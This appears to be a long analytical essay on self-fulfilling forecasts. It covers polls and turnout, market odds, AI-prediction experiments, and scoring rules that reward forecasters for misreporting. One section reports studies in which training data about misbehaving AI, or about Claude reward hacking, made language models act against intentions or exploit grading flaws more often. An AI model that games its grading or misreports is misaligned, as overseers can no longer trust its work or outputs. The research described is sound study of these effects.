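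A separate survey of 4,151 people tested how readers understand such forecasts. Some read that a Senate candidate would get 55% of the vote, and others read the equivalent statement that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning. The first group expected a vote share of 56.5% on average, and the second expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. About 93% of respondents said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw.

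Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the respondents were underconfident. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, could not see the basis for this objection, but there is one in the survey. People who read that the candidate had an 87% chance put the likelihood of victory at only 69.9%. They also overestimated the margin. Which error matters for turnout depends on whether people consider the odds or the margin when deciding whether to vote, and that cannot be determined from the survey.

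Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar studies with Lucy Shen, made what seems a better objection in the same exchange. Readers misjudge the margin most when one candidate is far ahead, but a huge number of people would have to stay home to change the winner of such a race. Probability forecasts mislead readers less in close races, where a few abstentions could matter. Urminsky and Shen found no significant effect on voting intentions across four studies with 854 people in total (p = 0.13). Urminsky acknowledged that an effect too small to detect in about 1,000 people could still exist among millions of voters.

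The largest field experiments also found no effect on turnout, though they used polls instead of probabilities. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, showed voters in 13 American states either the closest or the least close recent poll in their 2010 race for governor. Before seeing a poll, the median voter put the chance that fewer than 100 votes would decide the election at 10%, which was far too high. The closer poll raised voters' estimates by 2.5 percentage points, but official records showed no effect on whether they voted. In 2014 the researchers mailed postcards with such polls to about 125,000 people, and the results rule out a rise in turnout of more than 0.8 percentage points from the closer poll.

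Turnout tends to be higher in close elections. But these elections also attract more campaign spending, party contact and news coverage, and Gerber and colleagues estimate that voters' beliefs about closeness explain at most 13% of the pattern. Westwood and colleagues reply that nobody can check whether people read a postcard, and cite a study in which polls delivered by telephone affected turnout among the people reached. Vote shares also had no detectable effect in their own game, so the two sets of results are compatible. But the game leaves out civic duty, habit and campaigning, which may be most of why people vote.

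Natural experiments with exit polls give much larger effects. Some French overseas territories voted after the media had announced exit polls from mainland France, until a reform changed the timing. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimates that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and increased bandwagon voting. In the second round of the 2017 presidential election, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before voting ended in mainland France. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout fell by 3 to 4 points.

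These studies cover whole populations, so their estimates include the effects of conversations between neighbours and changes in campaigning. Gerber and colleagues treat that as a drawback, because they want to know how a voter's beliefs affect that same voter. It is an advantage for measuring a response function, because f should include every reaction. But an exit poll leaves little doubt about the result, so these effects are probably an upper limit for a forecast published weeks earlier.

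### Polls and support for policies

A forecast can also change which side people take. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum. They then gave each person a figure for the share of Americans who supported the policy, chosen at random between 20% and 80%, and asked again. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% raised the person's own support by about 8 points. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade agreements, where many people had no firm view. It was 6.3 points for troop withdrawals from Afghanistan and 3.5 points for public financing of elections, and neither of these was statistically significant.

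Dividing 8.1 by 60 gives an average slope of about 0.14, fairly close to the slope of 0.2 in the earlier example of a pollster and bandwagon voters. Rothschild and Malhotra conclude that polls can produce "opinion cascades", but a slope this low limits them. If some event raises support for a policy by 10 points, publishing the new poll adds about 1.4 points, the next poll adds about 0.2, and the total settles near 11.6. A cascade that kept growing would need a slope of at least 1. Some groups may have a slope that high on some issues, but the experiment does not show it. The experiment also measured opinions immediately after a single exposure, and the effect may fade within days or build up with repetition.

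A later experiment found an even smaller effect. According to a post on the LSE EUROPP blog, people who saw a poll of others' opinions gave similar answers to people who did not. Those who changed their beliefs about what others thought of vaccination after seeing the poll also tended to move towards the majority view themselves. But this comparison, unlike the first, is not between randomly assigned groups, and people who revise one belief easily may revise others easily too.

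### Market odds, journalists and officials

Market prices could affect an election if journalists report a price move and voters, donors or party officials then react. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) measured the first step. They identified 44,976 occasions in 2024 and 2025 when heavy one-sided trading moved a Polymarket price by at least five percentage points. They then searched 6,990 news articles for sentences that quoted the odds.

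News articles quoted a market's odds about 33% more often in the three days after such a price move than in that market's ordinary weeks. The effect appeared consistently in sports, politics, finance and cryptocurrency, but not in technology, culture or weather. Earlier trading volume predicted press coverage much better than the size of the move did. Only about 1.4% of the moves led to a quotation within a week.

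Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge that the same news may have moved the price and prompted the article. In about a quarter of cases, the first quotation came before the price move. They also have no data on readers. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* reports officials' warnings that poor odds could discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, but gives no evidence that this has happened.

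Nechepurenko proposes a "Signal Credibility Index" to predict which price moves will influence behaviour. The index multiplies how far the price keeps moving in the same direction, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely it is spread among different people. For the Polymarket price on Donald Trump in 2024, the index is about 0.15 after the June debate, when most of the price jump disappeared within four hours, and about 0.68 after the attempted assassination in July, when the jump lasted. Nechepurenko predicts weak effects on donors and journalists after the debate and strong effects after the assassination attempt.

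The index is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet compared it with what donors or journalists did. Two of its three inputs for these events are rough judgements. Testing it would also be difficult, because a price is more likely to stay up if traders have learned something real, and donors who react after a lasting move may be reacting to the same facts rather than to the price. Nechepurenko calls the size of the effect an open question, but treats it as established that elites respond far more than voters, citing an online voting experiment by Farjam (2021) and Rothschild and Malhotra, who tested no elites.

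Shortly before the 2016 election, James Comey, then director of the FBI, wrote to Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Clinton's emails. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes a newspaper account in which Comey later acknowledged that he had assumed Clinton would win, and that this affected his decision. If the letter lost Clinton votes, his confidence in her victory made it less likely. But he might have expected her to win without any published forecasts, and we can't tell from his account how he would have acted if forecasts had given her a 60% chance.

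### Financial markets and epidemics

A software error provides an unusually clean test of whether one forecast moves another. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live model misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' price on PredictIt, a betting market, then rose above 50%, and the yield on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts thought traders expected higher inflation under a Republican House.

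The traders could see the same partial counts, so some may have made the model's mistake independently. But little else was happening that could explain the rise in yields. If the model caused the rise, the answer to a question about that evening's bond yields would have depended on the election forecast.

Other financial examples are harder to interpret. After a high inflation figure in April 2024, the market-implied chance that the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day. Nechepurenko counts this among the strongest evidence for reflexive prices, because traders and firms use such probabilities to hedge and plan. However, the inflation figure gave the Federal Reserve a reason not to cut rates whether or not anyone published the probability.

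The usual example for epidemics is a forecast from the summer of 2014 that there might be 1.4 million cases of Ebola by early 2015, far more than occurred. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* recounts that people later described the forecast as a "call to arms" that helped bring about the international response. The forecast assumed no further intervention, so the lower number of cases after the response did not show that it was wrong. Governments were also receiving reports of deaths, and nobody can say how much of the response the forecast caused without knowing what governments would have done after a forecast of, say, 200,000 cases.

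### People who think an AI has predicted them

Forecasts about one person's choice are easier to study, because an experimenter can repeat them with hundreds of people. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four such studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's problem. A participant may take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 only if an AI has already predicted that the participant will take Box B alone, and otherwise it is empty.

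Since the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1 more. But someone who thinks the AI is usually right may expect to find $3 in Box B after taking only that box, and nothing in it after taking both. In the first two studies, with 801 people, about 43% took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with about 18% when they believed a random device had filled the box. The odds of giving up the sure dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70), although neither case involved a real prediction.

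Participants did not know what the AI had predicted when they chose, so the result shows only that being the subject of a prediction changes behaviour. This is the comparison Kopec makes between spreading a prediction and withholding it. A response function would show how behaviour varies with the content of the prediction, which this result does not. The effect is not specific to AI. In a third study, which used imaginary situations such as a job search, people gave up the sure benefit in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's.

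Some participants may also have misunderstood the task, although they had to pass a comprehension check. One said they expected the AI to predict that they would choose the option with the guaranteed dollar, so they chose the other one. If the AI had made that prediction, Box B would have been empty and the participant would have earned nothing.

The fourth study comes closer to measuring a response function. Its 201 participants made the choice five times and learned the AI's prediction and their earnings after each round. The AI always predicted Box B alone for one group and both boxes for the other. Over the five rounds, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

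Simple learning from payoffs explains most of the observed pattern. When the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty. Anyone who took only Box B earned nothing and had a reason to switch, while anyone who took both earned $1, and the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6%. When the AI always predicted Box B alone, people earned $3 or $4 and had less reason to change, and the share hardly moved. Participants who repeated choices that paid and dropped choices that did not would produce this pattern without any faith in AI. If they were conforming to the predictions, the share taking only Box B should have risen when the AI always predicted that choice.

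Some evidence supports Naito and Shirado. A careful learner in the first group would notice that Box B was always full and start taking both boxes for the extra dollar, but the group as a whole did not shift toward taking both. The 30.6% is also twice the 15.3% who took only Box B with a random device in the second study. But this comparison is between different studies, and participants in the second chose only once. Five rounds may also be too few for everyone to learn. A better control would give people five rounds with a Box B that was always empty for some reason unrelated to prediction.

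The influence is still self-fulfilling in the sense used here. By the last round, about 69% of participants took both boxes when the AI predicted that they would, compared with about 51% when it predicted that they would not. But the prediction influenced participants mainly by determining what was in the box, much as a lender's forecast of default makes default more likely by raising the borrower's interest payments.

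### Language models trained on predictions about AI

Language models learn from text that includes many forecasts of how AI systems will behave. Researchers can measure this text's influence fairly directly by training copies of a model that differ only in their training data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data containing different amounts of writing about AI. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that act against people's intentions made the models do so more often in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of such behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training as assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

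Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. They trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to do this, without showing examples. Reward hacking increased when the documents claimed that Claude does it and decreased when they claimed that it doesn't. Further standard training removed the most severe forms.

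Both results suggest that predictions about AI can be self-fulfilling, and the second is hard to explain as copying because the documents contained no demonstrations. The experiments show that such predictions can change a model's behaviour. But the researchers added far more text on one theme than a few published forecasts would contribute, so the results give little evidence of how much an ordinary article predicting misbehaviour matters.

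### Comparing the effects

| What changed | Measured effect | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of winning, from 50% to 70% (Westwood and colleagues) | 3.4 points less voting in a game | Lower turnout; effect on the winner unclear |
| Closer poll instead of a less close one (Gerber and colleagues) | At most 0.8 points more turnout | None detected |
| Knowledge of exit polls (Morton and colleagues) | About 11 points less turnout | Lower turnout, with more votes for the expected winner |
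| Stated public support, from 20% to 80% (Rothschild and Malhotra) | About 8 points more support | Self-fulfilling |
| AI's prediction, from one box to both (Naito and Shirado) | About 18 points more people taking both | Self-fulfilling, mainly through payoffs |

When the figures in ordinary polls and forecasts change, the resulting changes in opinion and turnout are small by comparison. If these effects are typical, an election forecast usually has only one value that would still be accurate after publication, and a pollster who ignores the forecast's influence will be wrong by a point or two at most. An effect of that size could still decide a very close race. The direction of the effect is less certain than its size, because a forecast can attract votes to the leader while persuading the leader's supporters that they don't need to vote.

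Forecasts probably have much more influence when one institution acts on them under a fixed rule, as when the cancer centre withheld radiotherapy from patients below a cut-off. Depositors may also respond sharply, because those who expect others to withdraw can lose money by waiting, whereas voters gain little by joining the majority. Evidence from voters therefore gives little reason to expect a weak response from depositors.

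## Whether scoring rules still reward honest forecasts

A forecaster who knows how depositors will react to a printed number can work out which forecast would be accurate, but may score better by reporting a different one. A forecast is honest here if the forecaster would believe it once the newspaper had printed it, so it is a fixed point of the response function as the forecaster understands it.

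### Accuracy and predictability

If the forecaster reports p, the event happens with probability f(p), so the expected Brier loss is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. The second is the variance of the event, which is greatest when the chance is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. Because the variance now depends on the forecast, the forecaster can reduce the loss both by being accurate and by making the event easier to predict.

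Suppose f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p. The only accurate forecast is 30%, but it does not have the lowest expected loss.

| Report | Actual chance | Squared error | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 23.3% | 28.7% | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.2073 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.0256 | 0.1924 | 0.2180 |

The best report is 23.3%. This is the *score-maximising forecast*, the one with the best expected score after accounting for the forecast's own effect on the event. Papers on performative prediction call it performatively optimal.

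Small misreports improve the expected score because the squared error barely changes near its minimum, while the variance changes in proportion to the size of the misreport. Reporting 29% instead of 30% adds about 0.00006 to the error term and reduces the variance by 0.0008.

The forecaster exaggerates here, moving away from 50%, because the influence is self-fulfilling. Self-defeating influence moves the best report toward 50% instead. If f(p) = 0.64 − 0.6p, the accurate forecast is 40% and the best report is 42.7%, which lowers the actual chance to 38.4%. Honesty is still best in the wheat example, f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, but only because its fixed point is 50%, where a small change in the chance has almost no effect on the variance.

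When a forecast is strongly self-fulfilling, an extreme report can score better than an accurate one. Suppose that reporting a probability p makes the event's actual probability f(p) = 0.16 + 0.6p. The accurate forecast is then 40%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.24. Reporting 0% leaves a 16% chance of the event but reduces the expected loss to 0.16. Whenever f is a straight line with a slope above 0.5, the report with the lowest expected Brier loss is either 0% or 100%.

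Forecasters gain less from manipulation when their influence is weaker, and a forecaster who misjudges that influence can lose by trying. Suppose the forecaster reports 23.3%, expecting depositors to react, but nobody reads the newspaper and the chance stays at 30%. The expected loss is then 0.2144, which is 0.0044 higher than for an honest report of 30%. If depositors had reacted as expected, the manipulation would have lowered the expected loss by 0.0027. This risk may keep forecasters honest in practice when influence is weak and poorly understood, but it won't deter a forecaster who knows the response function well.

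### Why other proper rules have the same problem

Let G(q) be the expected score of a forecaster who honestly reports q when an event's chance is q, with higher scores better. A rule is *strictly proper* if honesty is the only best strategy when the forecast has no influence on the event. This requires G to be strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, so G cannot be flat. Under any strictly proper rule, honest forecasters therefore expect higher scores for some events than for others, which gives them a reason to prefer the higher-scoring events.

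Oesterheld and colleagues show that at an accurate forecast p, the expected score changes at the rate f′(p)G′(p) as the report moves, where f′ and G′ are the slopes of f and G. An accurate forecast strictly between 0% and 100% can therefore be the best report only if f′(p) is zero, so that the forecast has no influence at that point, or G′(p) is zero, so that G is at its minimum. They prove that if a smooth response function is drawn at random from a broad class, the probability that either condition holds at such a forecast is zero. They also show that for any strictly proper rule and any forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a response function that has that forecast as its only fixed point and still rewards misreporting.

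These results show that forecasters can almost always improve their scores at least slightly by misreporting, but they don't show that the misreporting is large. They also don't cover forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. If publishing a 100% forecast of a bank run would guarantee the run, that forecast is accurate and has a Brier loss of zero.

When there are several accurate forecasts, the scoring rule also affects which one the forecaster prefers. In the bank-run example, the expected Brier loss is 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. A forecaster who reports only accurate forecasts would avoid 60% but be indifferent between 10% and 90%, even though a run is improbable at one and probable at the other. Because G is convex, an accurate forecast that lies between two others never has the best expected score of the three under any strictly proper rule.

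A forecaster who cares only about the Brier score would choose none of the three. Reporting 100% makes the actual chance 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054, the lowest possible. The best report near the lower end is about 3%, which makes the actual chance 8% and the expected loss 0.078. The Brier score therefore rewards a forecast that is off by five points and makes the bank very likely to fail, even though the bank would probably have survived an accurate forecast of 10%.

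### How large the errors can be

For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the error of the best report is

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p),

where G″ measures how sharply G curves. Under the Brier score, the ratio G′/G″ is the report's distance from 50%. In the first example this gives 0.2 × 26.7 = 5.3 points, which is exactly the error of the best report. Since no report is more than 50 points from 50%, the error can never exceed half of the steepest slope of f.

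Rothschild and Malhotra measured a slope of about 0.14 for policy support. If the response to a forecast had the same slope, the error would be at most 7 points. This is only a rough guide, because they measured opinions and not the chance of an event.

The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, has a tighter limit of about 0.22 times the slope. In the first example, the best report under this rule is 24.8%, and the actual chance is 29.0%. Under this rule, 0% is never the best report for an event that might happen, because the penalty would be infinite if it did. This matters for rare events, where a forecast of 0% can be close to the actual chance in percentage points but dangerously mislead anyone deciding whether to insure.

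Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score to see how large errors might be with more than two outcomes. They drew 1,000 linear response functions at random and searched for the best report in each, abandoning 52 searches that took more than two minutes. In the other 948 cases, the mean distance between the reported and actual probabilities was 0.100, about the size of an error such as putting 7 percentage points too much on one outcome and 7 too little on another. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138.

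The errors depended at least as much on how far the accurate forecast was from equal probabilities (correlation 0.41) as on the strength of the influence (correlation 0.31).

The random functions in these simulations give forecasts a lot of influence. Their average strength was about 0.56, meaning that a shift in the forecast could move the actual probabilities by up to 56% as much. That is about four times the slope in the experiment on policy support, so the errors are probably smaller for election forecasts than in the simulations, though they may not be for forecasts of bank runs.

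### Rules that limit the error

For yes/no questions, choosing a rule with a small G′/G″ lowers the bound. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with exponential functions. One such rule gives a score of e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it does not, where K is a constant. The ratio is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most the slope of f divided by K. In the first example with K = 20, the best report is 31.25% and the actual chance is 30.25%. The forecaster now errs upwards because this rule gives honest forecasters higher expected scores for likelier events.

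The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously. If the payments are in dollars, an honest forecaster expects about 37 cents when the chance is 10% and $3.3 million when it is 90%. The cost of a small misreport grows in the same proportion. Paying in a smaller currency would not help, because the ratio would still be almost nine million. The ratio for chances of 25% and 75% is about 22,000.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a small guaranteed error has this defect. Keeping G′ small relative to G″ requires G′ to grow at a high percentage rate, so the stakes grow exponentially. A human expert would have little reason to be careful with the low-stakes forecasts, and an AI system trained with such a rule might make them much less accurately.

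Under the exponential rule, the forecaster also earns more from some accurate forecasts than from others. In the bank-run example, a steep enough version makes it most profitable to report a chance of a run close to 90%. The newspaper could reverse this by asking for the chance that the bank does *not* suffer a run. The most profitable report would then imply a chance of a run close to 10%. But the newspaper would have to know which accurate forecast is better for the public and design the payments around it.

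With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength. The possible forecasts form a triangle, and the forecaster can move along a line of forecasts that would all earn the same expected score if they were accurate. Suppose people respond to such a move in a way that shifts the actual probabilities towards ones for which the rule gives a higher expected score. The forecaster gains from that shift and loses from the inaccuracy, but a steeper rule multiplies both by the same factor, so misreporting still earns a higher expected score.

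The theorem leaves room for a scoring rule far better than the Brier score, although nobody has shown that one exists. When influence is weak, the error that the proof shows to be unavoidable is only about 1.3% of the influence's strength, while the Brier score guarantees that the error with three outcomes is at most about 82% of it.

### Learners with no regret and markets of small traders

A forecaster who learns from results may become honest under an ordinary scoring rule, depending on how they judge past mistakes. One measure of these mistakes is *regret*, the amount by which some alternative forecasts would have outscored the forecaster's own. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the forecaster scores the alternatives on the events that actually happened, ignoring any effect the alternatives would have had on those events.

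Suppose the newspaper prints 23.3% for many similar banks, and 28.7% of them fail. Forecasts of 28.7% would have had an average loss 0.0028 lower on the same outcomes, so the learner has regret and raises its forecast. At 30%, 30% of the banks fail. No other forecast would have done better on those outcomes, so the learner has no regret, even though its average loss is higher than at 23.3%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, average regret goes to zero in the long run if and only if average inaccuracy does. This can happen without the forecasts settling on one value. In the bank-run example, they could alternate between 10% and 90%.

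The comparison is unrealistic in that it ignores the forecast's effect on the banks. If the newspaper had printed 28.7%, about 29.7% of them would have failed. A learner that accounted for this effect, by comparing the losses that different forecasts would have produced, would end up at 23.3%. So learning leads to honest forecasts only if the learner ignores its own influence. The designer of a learning system may be able to ensure this, but a newspaper that pays an expert by total score cannot.

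Markets can weaken the incentive to misreport by dividing influence over the event among traders. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each trader submits one forecast and is scored on it. The market forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital, and only the market forecast affects the event. A trader who misreports has their score reduced for the full inaccuracy of their own forecast, but moves the market forecast only in proportion to their weight. If that move makes the event more predictable, the other traders benefit too.

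With the first response function and equal traders under the Brier score, the market forecast approaches 30% quickly as the number of traders rises:

| Traders | Market forecast | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | 28.7% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 29.4% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 29.9% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 30.0% |

A single large trader can make the market forecast differ from the actual chance. If one trader has half the weight and many tiny traders share the rest, the market forecast is 28.6% and the actual chance is 29.7%. The small traders each report 29.7%, so readers would get a more accurate forecast from them than from the market. But if all readers relied on the small traders, those traders' forecasts would become the ones that influence the outcome, and the model would no longer apply.

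The model assumes that everyone knows the response function and forecasts once, at the same time. It also leaves out private information, collusion and any stake in the event beyond the score. Small traders who agreed to misreport together could recover the single forecaster's gain. The result shows only that the market will be near some fixed point, so in the bank-run example a market of small traders could settle near 90% as well as near 10%.

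### Audits and repeated outcomes

Two other repairs go beyond scoring one forecast against one outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits. The forecaster receives a score from a proper rule, minus a penalty if an audit uncovers a misreport. Audits are more likely to uncover large misreports than small ones. In one version, the chance of the event moves from its original value towards the forecast. For example, if the original chance is 30% and it moves a fifth of the way to the newspaper's forecast p, the new chance is f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p.

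Adding audits to a proper scoring rule reduces misreporting but doesn't eliminate it unless the original chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. If the expected penalty equals the squared distance between the report and 30%, the best report under the Brier score rises from 23.3% to 27.5%. A penalty ten times as large raises it to 29.6%. Very small misreports still benefit the forecaster because the penalty, like the squared error, barely changes near its minimum.

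Chan proposes replacing the score with a flat fee and keeping the audits. The forecaster can then affect only the expected penalty, which is lowest for an honest report. This requires an audit that can tell an honest report from a dishonest one. Chan acknowledges that the auditor in the model in effect knows the true chance, but an auditor who knew that would not need a forecaster. Auditing might still be easier than forecasting if, for example, a court could demand a bank's internal documents and find a different number from the one reported. But such an audit would not catch a forecaster who sincerely reported a careless guess, and a flat fee does not reward taking more care. Chan also finds it unclear how to penalize an algorithm.

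Chan's audits make the forecaster report the chance as it was *before* the forecast was published, which may not be accurate afterwards. In Chan's second version, extreme forecasts pull the chance towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory seems certain. If the original chance is 30%, publishing 30% raises it to 33.2%, so an audit that forced the forecaster to report 30% would make the published forecast wrong by about three points. The accurate forecast is about 32.5%, because publishing it moves the chance to that same figure.

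Boeken and colleagues instead remove the part of the loss that rewards predictability. The newspaper cannot calculate the variance without knowing f(p), but it can estimate it if the same forecast applies to several similar events. If a share s of n events happen, the forecaster's loss is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

Its expected value is (p − f(p))². In the first example, the expected loss is zero for a report of 30% and 0.0028 for a report of 23.3%, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. All accurate forecasts have an expected loss of zero, so in the bank-run example the forecaster has no reason to prefer any one of 10%, 60% and 90% to the others. Boeken and colleagues give a similar estimator for numerical outcomes.

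Two events are enough to make honesty the best strategy, but the loss is noisy. A forecaster who correctly reports a 30% chance of failure for each of two banks has a loss of 0.49 if both fail, 0.09 if neither fails and −0.21 if only one does. With two events that each have probability p, the standard deviation of an honest forecaster's loss is p(1 − p). This is highest at 50%, so a forecaster who dislikes risk would still prefer predictable events, though using more events reduces the problem.

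The events also have to be independent. If two banks always fail together, s is either 0 or 1, the subtracted term is zero, and the loss is just the ordinary Brier loss. This seriously limits the method's use for bank runs, since panic at one bank often spreads to others. Like Perdomo's randomised forecasts, the method needs similar cases that recur, so it cannot score a forecast of a single election.

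### Beliefs that affect their own truth

The same conflict can arise when nobody publishes a forecast. Some philosophers hold that accuracy is the fundamental aim of belief, and that rules of rational belief are justified because they serve that aim. In 2013 Hilary Greaves challenged this view with cases in which a person's *credence*, or degree of belief, affects the event it is about.

In *Promotion*, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Only a credence of 50% matches her chance, and it also has the lowest expected Brier loss, so the Brier score rewards the accurate forecast in this case.

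In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and confidence helps him. Whatever credence x he has in success, his chance of success is also x. His expected loss is x(1 − x), which is zero at 0% and 100% and higher in between. If Bob aims only to maximise accuracy, he should therefore be certain, but he has no reason to prefer certain success to certain failure.

In *Imps*, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x. If Emily is certain that the first child is there, she is right about that child but can do no better than a credence of 50% for each of the others, for a total expected Brier loss of 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can predict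 this with certainty, so her only loss is 1, for the first child. It therefore seems that if Emily wants her credences to be as accurate as possible, she should deny what she plainly sees.

Greaves argued from such cases that an approach based on maximising accuracy cannot capture what we ordinarily mean by rational belief. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that the approach survives if it judges beliefs by how well they fit the world rather than by what adopting them causes. If Emily accepts the bribe, she expects all ten children to come out, and she knows that being certain of all eleven would fit that world better than her own beliefs do. Her beliefs therefore fail by her own standards, even though switching to the better-fitting ones would change the children's behaviour and leave her less accurate. If she refuses the bribe, no other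 set of beliefs looks better to her.

Konek and Levinstein's argument relies on an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes down the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the record. They think beliefs are like the detective's record. A detective who slipped some butter into the basket would make his record true, but he would not be a better observer.

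A credence passes this test if it is the best one given the world that results from it, so the test selects fixed points. It gives the intuitive answers in *Promotion* and *Imps*. In *Leap* it allows Bob any credence, so he has to choose on other grounds, such as wanting to survive.

A critic could object that if accuracy is all that matters in belief, it is odd to prefer less of it. Konek and Levinstein partly agree, accepting that taking the bribe is the best *action* for someone who wants only accuracy, but they deny that this makes the resulting belief rational. This seems right about *Imps*, though someone who sees rationality purely as a means to accuracy may think it gives up the original idea.

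The *Counterfactualism Handout* takes the opposite view. It argues against the norm that people should believe what is in fact likely given their evidence, and responds to the objection that its alternative permits bribes like Emily's. It cites a closely related proposal by Barnett (2023) that people may assert whatever would be sufficiently likely to be true if they asserted it. This is a natural rule for published statements. It would let a newspaper say that a bank will probably fail, or that it will probably survive, as long as saying so would make that outcome probable enough.

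Konek and Levinstein's reply does less to solve the newspaper's problem, because printing a forecast is an action. A forecaster paid by the Brier score can print 23.3% while correctly believing that the chance is now 28.7%. The forecaster's belief is already accurate, so a better account of rational belief would not remove the incentive to misreport.

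## Conditional questions and decision markets

When a forecast affects an event only by prompting someone to act, a forecaster can avoid this influence by giving a *conditional forecast*, which is the chance of the event if someone takes a stated action. In the earlier outbreak example, no single number was accurate, because officials imposed social distancing only if the forecast was above 50%. But a forecaster can say that the chance of an outbreak is 0% with distancing and 100% without it. Both numbers are still accurate after the officials read them and choose distancing, which prevents the outbreak.

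### When conditioning removes the influence

Boeken and colleagues describe the requirement with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

forecast → action → outcome

The diagram must have no arrow directly from the forecast to the outcome, and no hidden factor that affects both the action and the outcome. The chance of the outcome given the action is then the same whatever the forecaster publishes, so exactly one conditional forecast is accurate.

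A bank run does not meet the first requirement. A newspaper could print the chance of a run with a government guarantee and the chance without one, but some depositors who saw an alarming figure would withdraw their money even if the government did nothing.

The second requirement is easier to overlook. Suppose a new strain of a disease is equally likely to be severe or mild, and officials learn privately which it is. With distancing, the chance of an outbreak is 40% for a severe strain and 10% for a mild one. If the published forecasts are reassuring, officials impose distancing only when they know the strain is severe, so an outbreak follows 40% of the time when they act. If the forecasts are alarming, officials impose distancing whatever the strain, and an outbreak follows 25% of the time. The accurate conditional forecast again depends on what the forecaster publishes, because the published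 forecast changes how likely the strain is to be severe when officials act.

Boeken and colleagues prove that if a diagram does not meet these requirements, the diagram alone cannot guarantee that an accurate conditional forecast exists. One may still exist in a particular case.

A conditional forecast can also still affect the outcome if the action is described vaguely. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about each nearby restaurant without settling what they would order there. A forecast that they won't enjoy a restaurant may lead them to order something cheap, so it still affects the meal. "Social distancing" has the same problem if it could mean either closing schools or asking people to stay at home.

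### Forecasts about actions that nobody takes

A decision-maker can check only the forecast for the action they take. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed how a forecaster can exploit this. Suppose a company will pick whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% for A and 25% for B. Boeken and colleagues use the Brier score in their version of the example, and under that score the forecaster does better by understating A.

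| Report for A | Report for B | Company picks | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 0.19 |

The forecaster gains because B's result is easier to predict. The false number for A doesn't lower the forecaster's score, since the company never finds out how A would have gone, but it halves the company's chance of success. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this if the company always picks the action with the best forecast.

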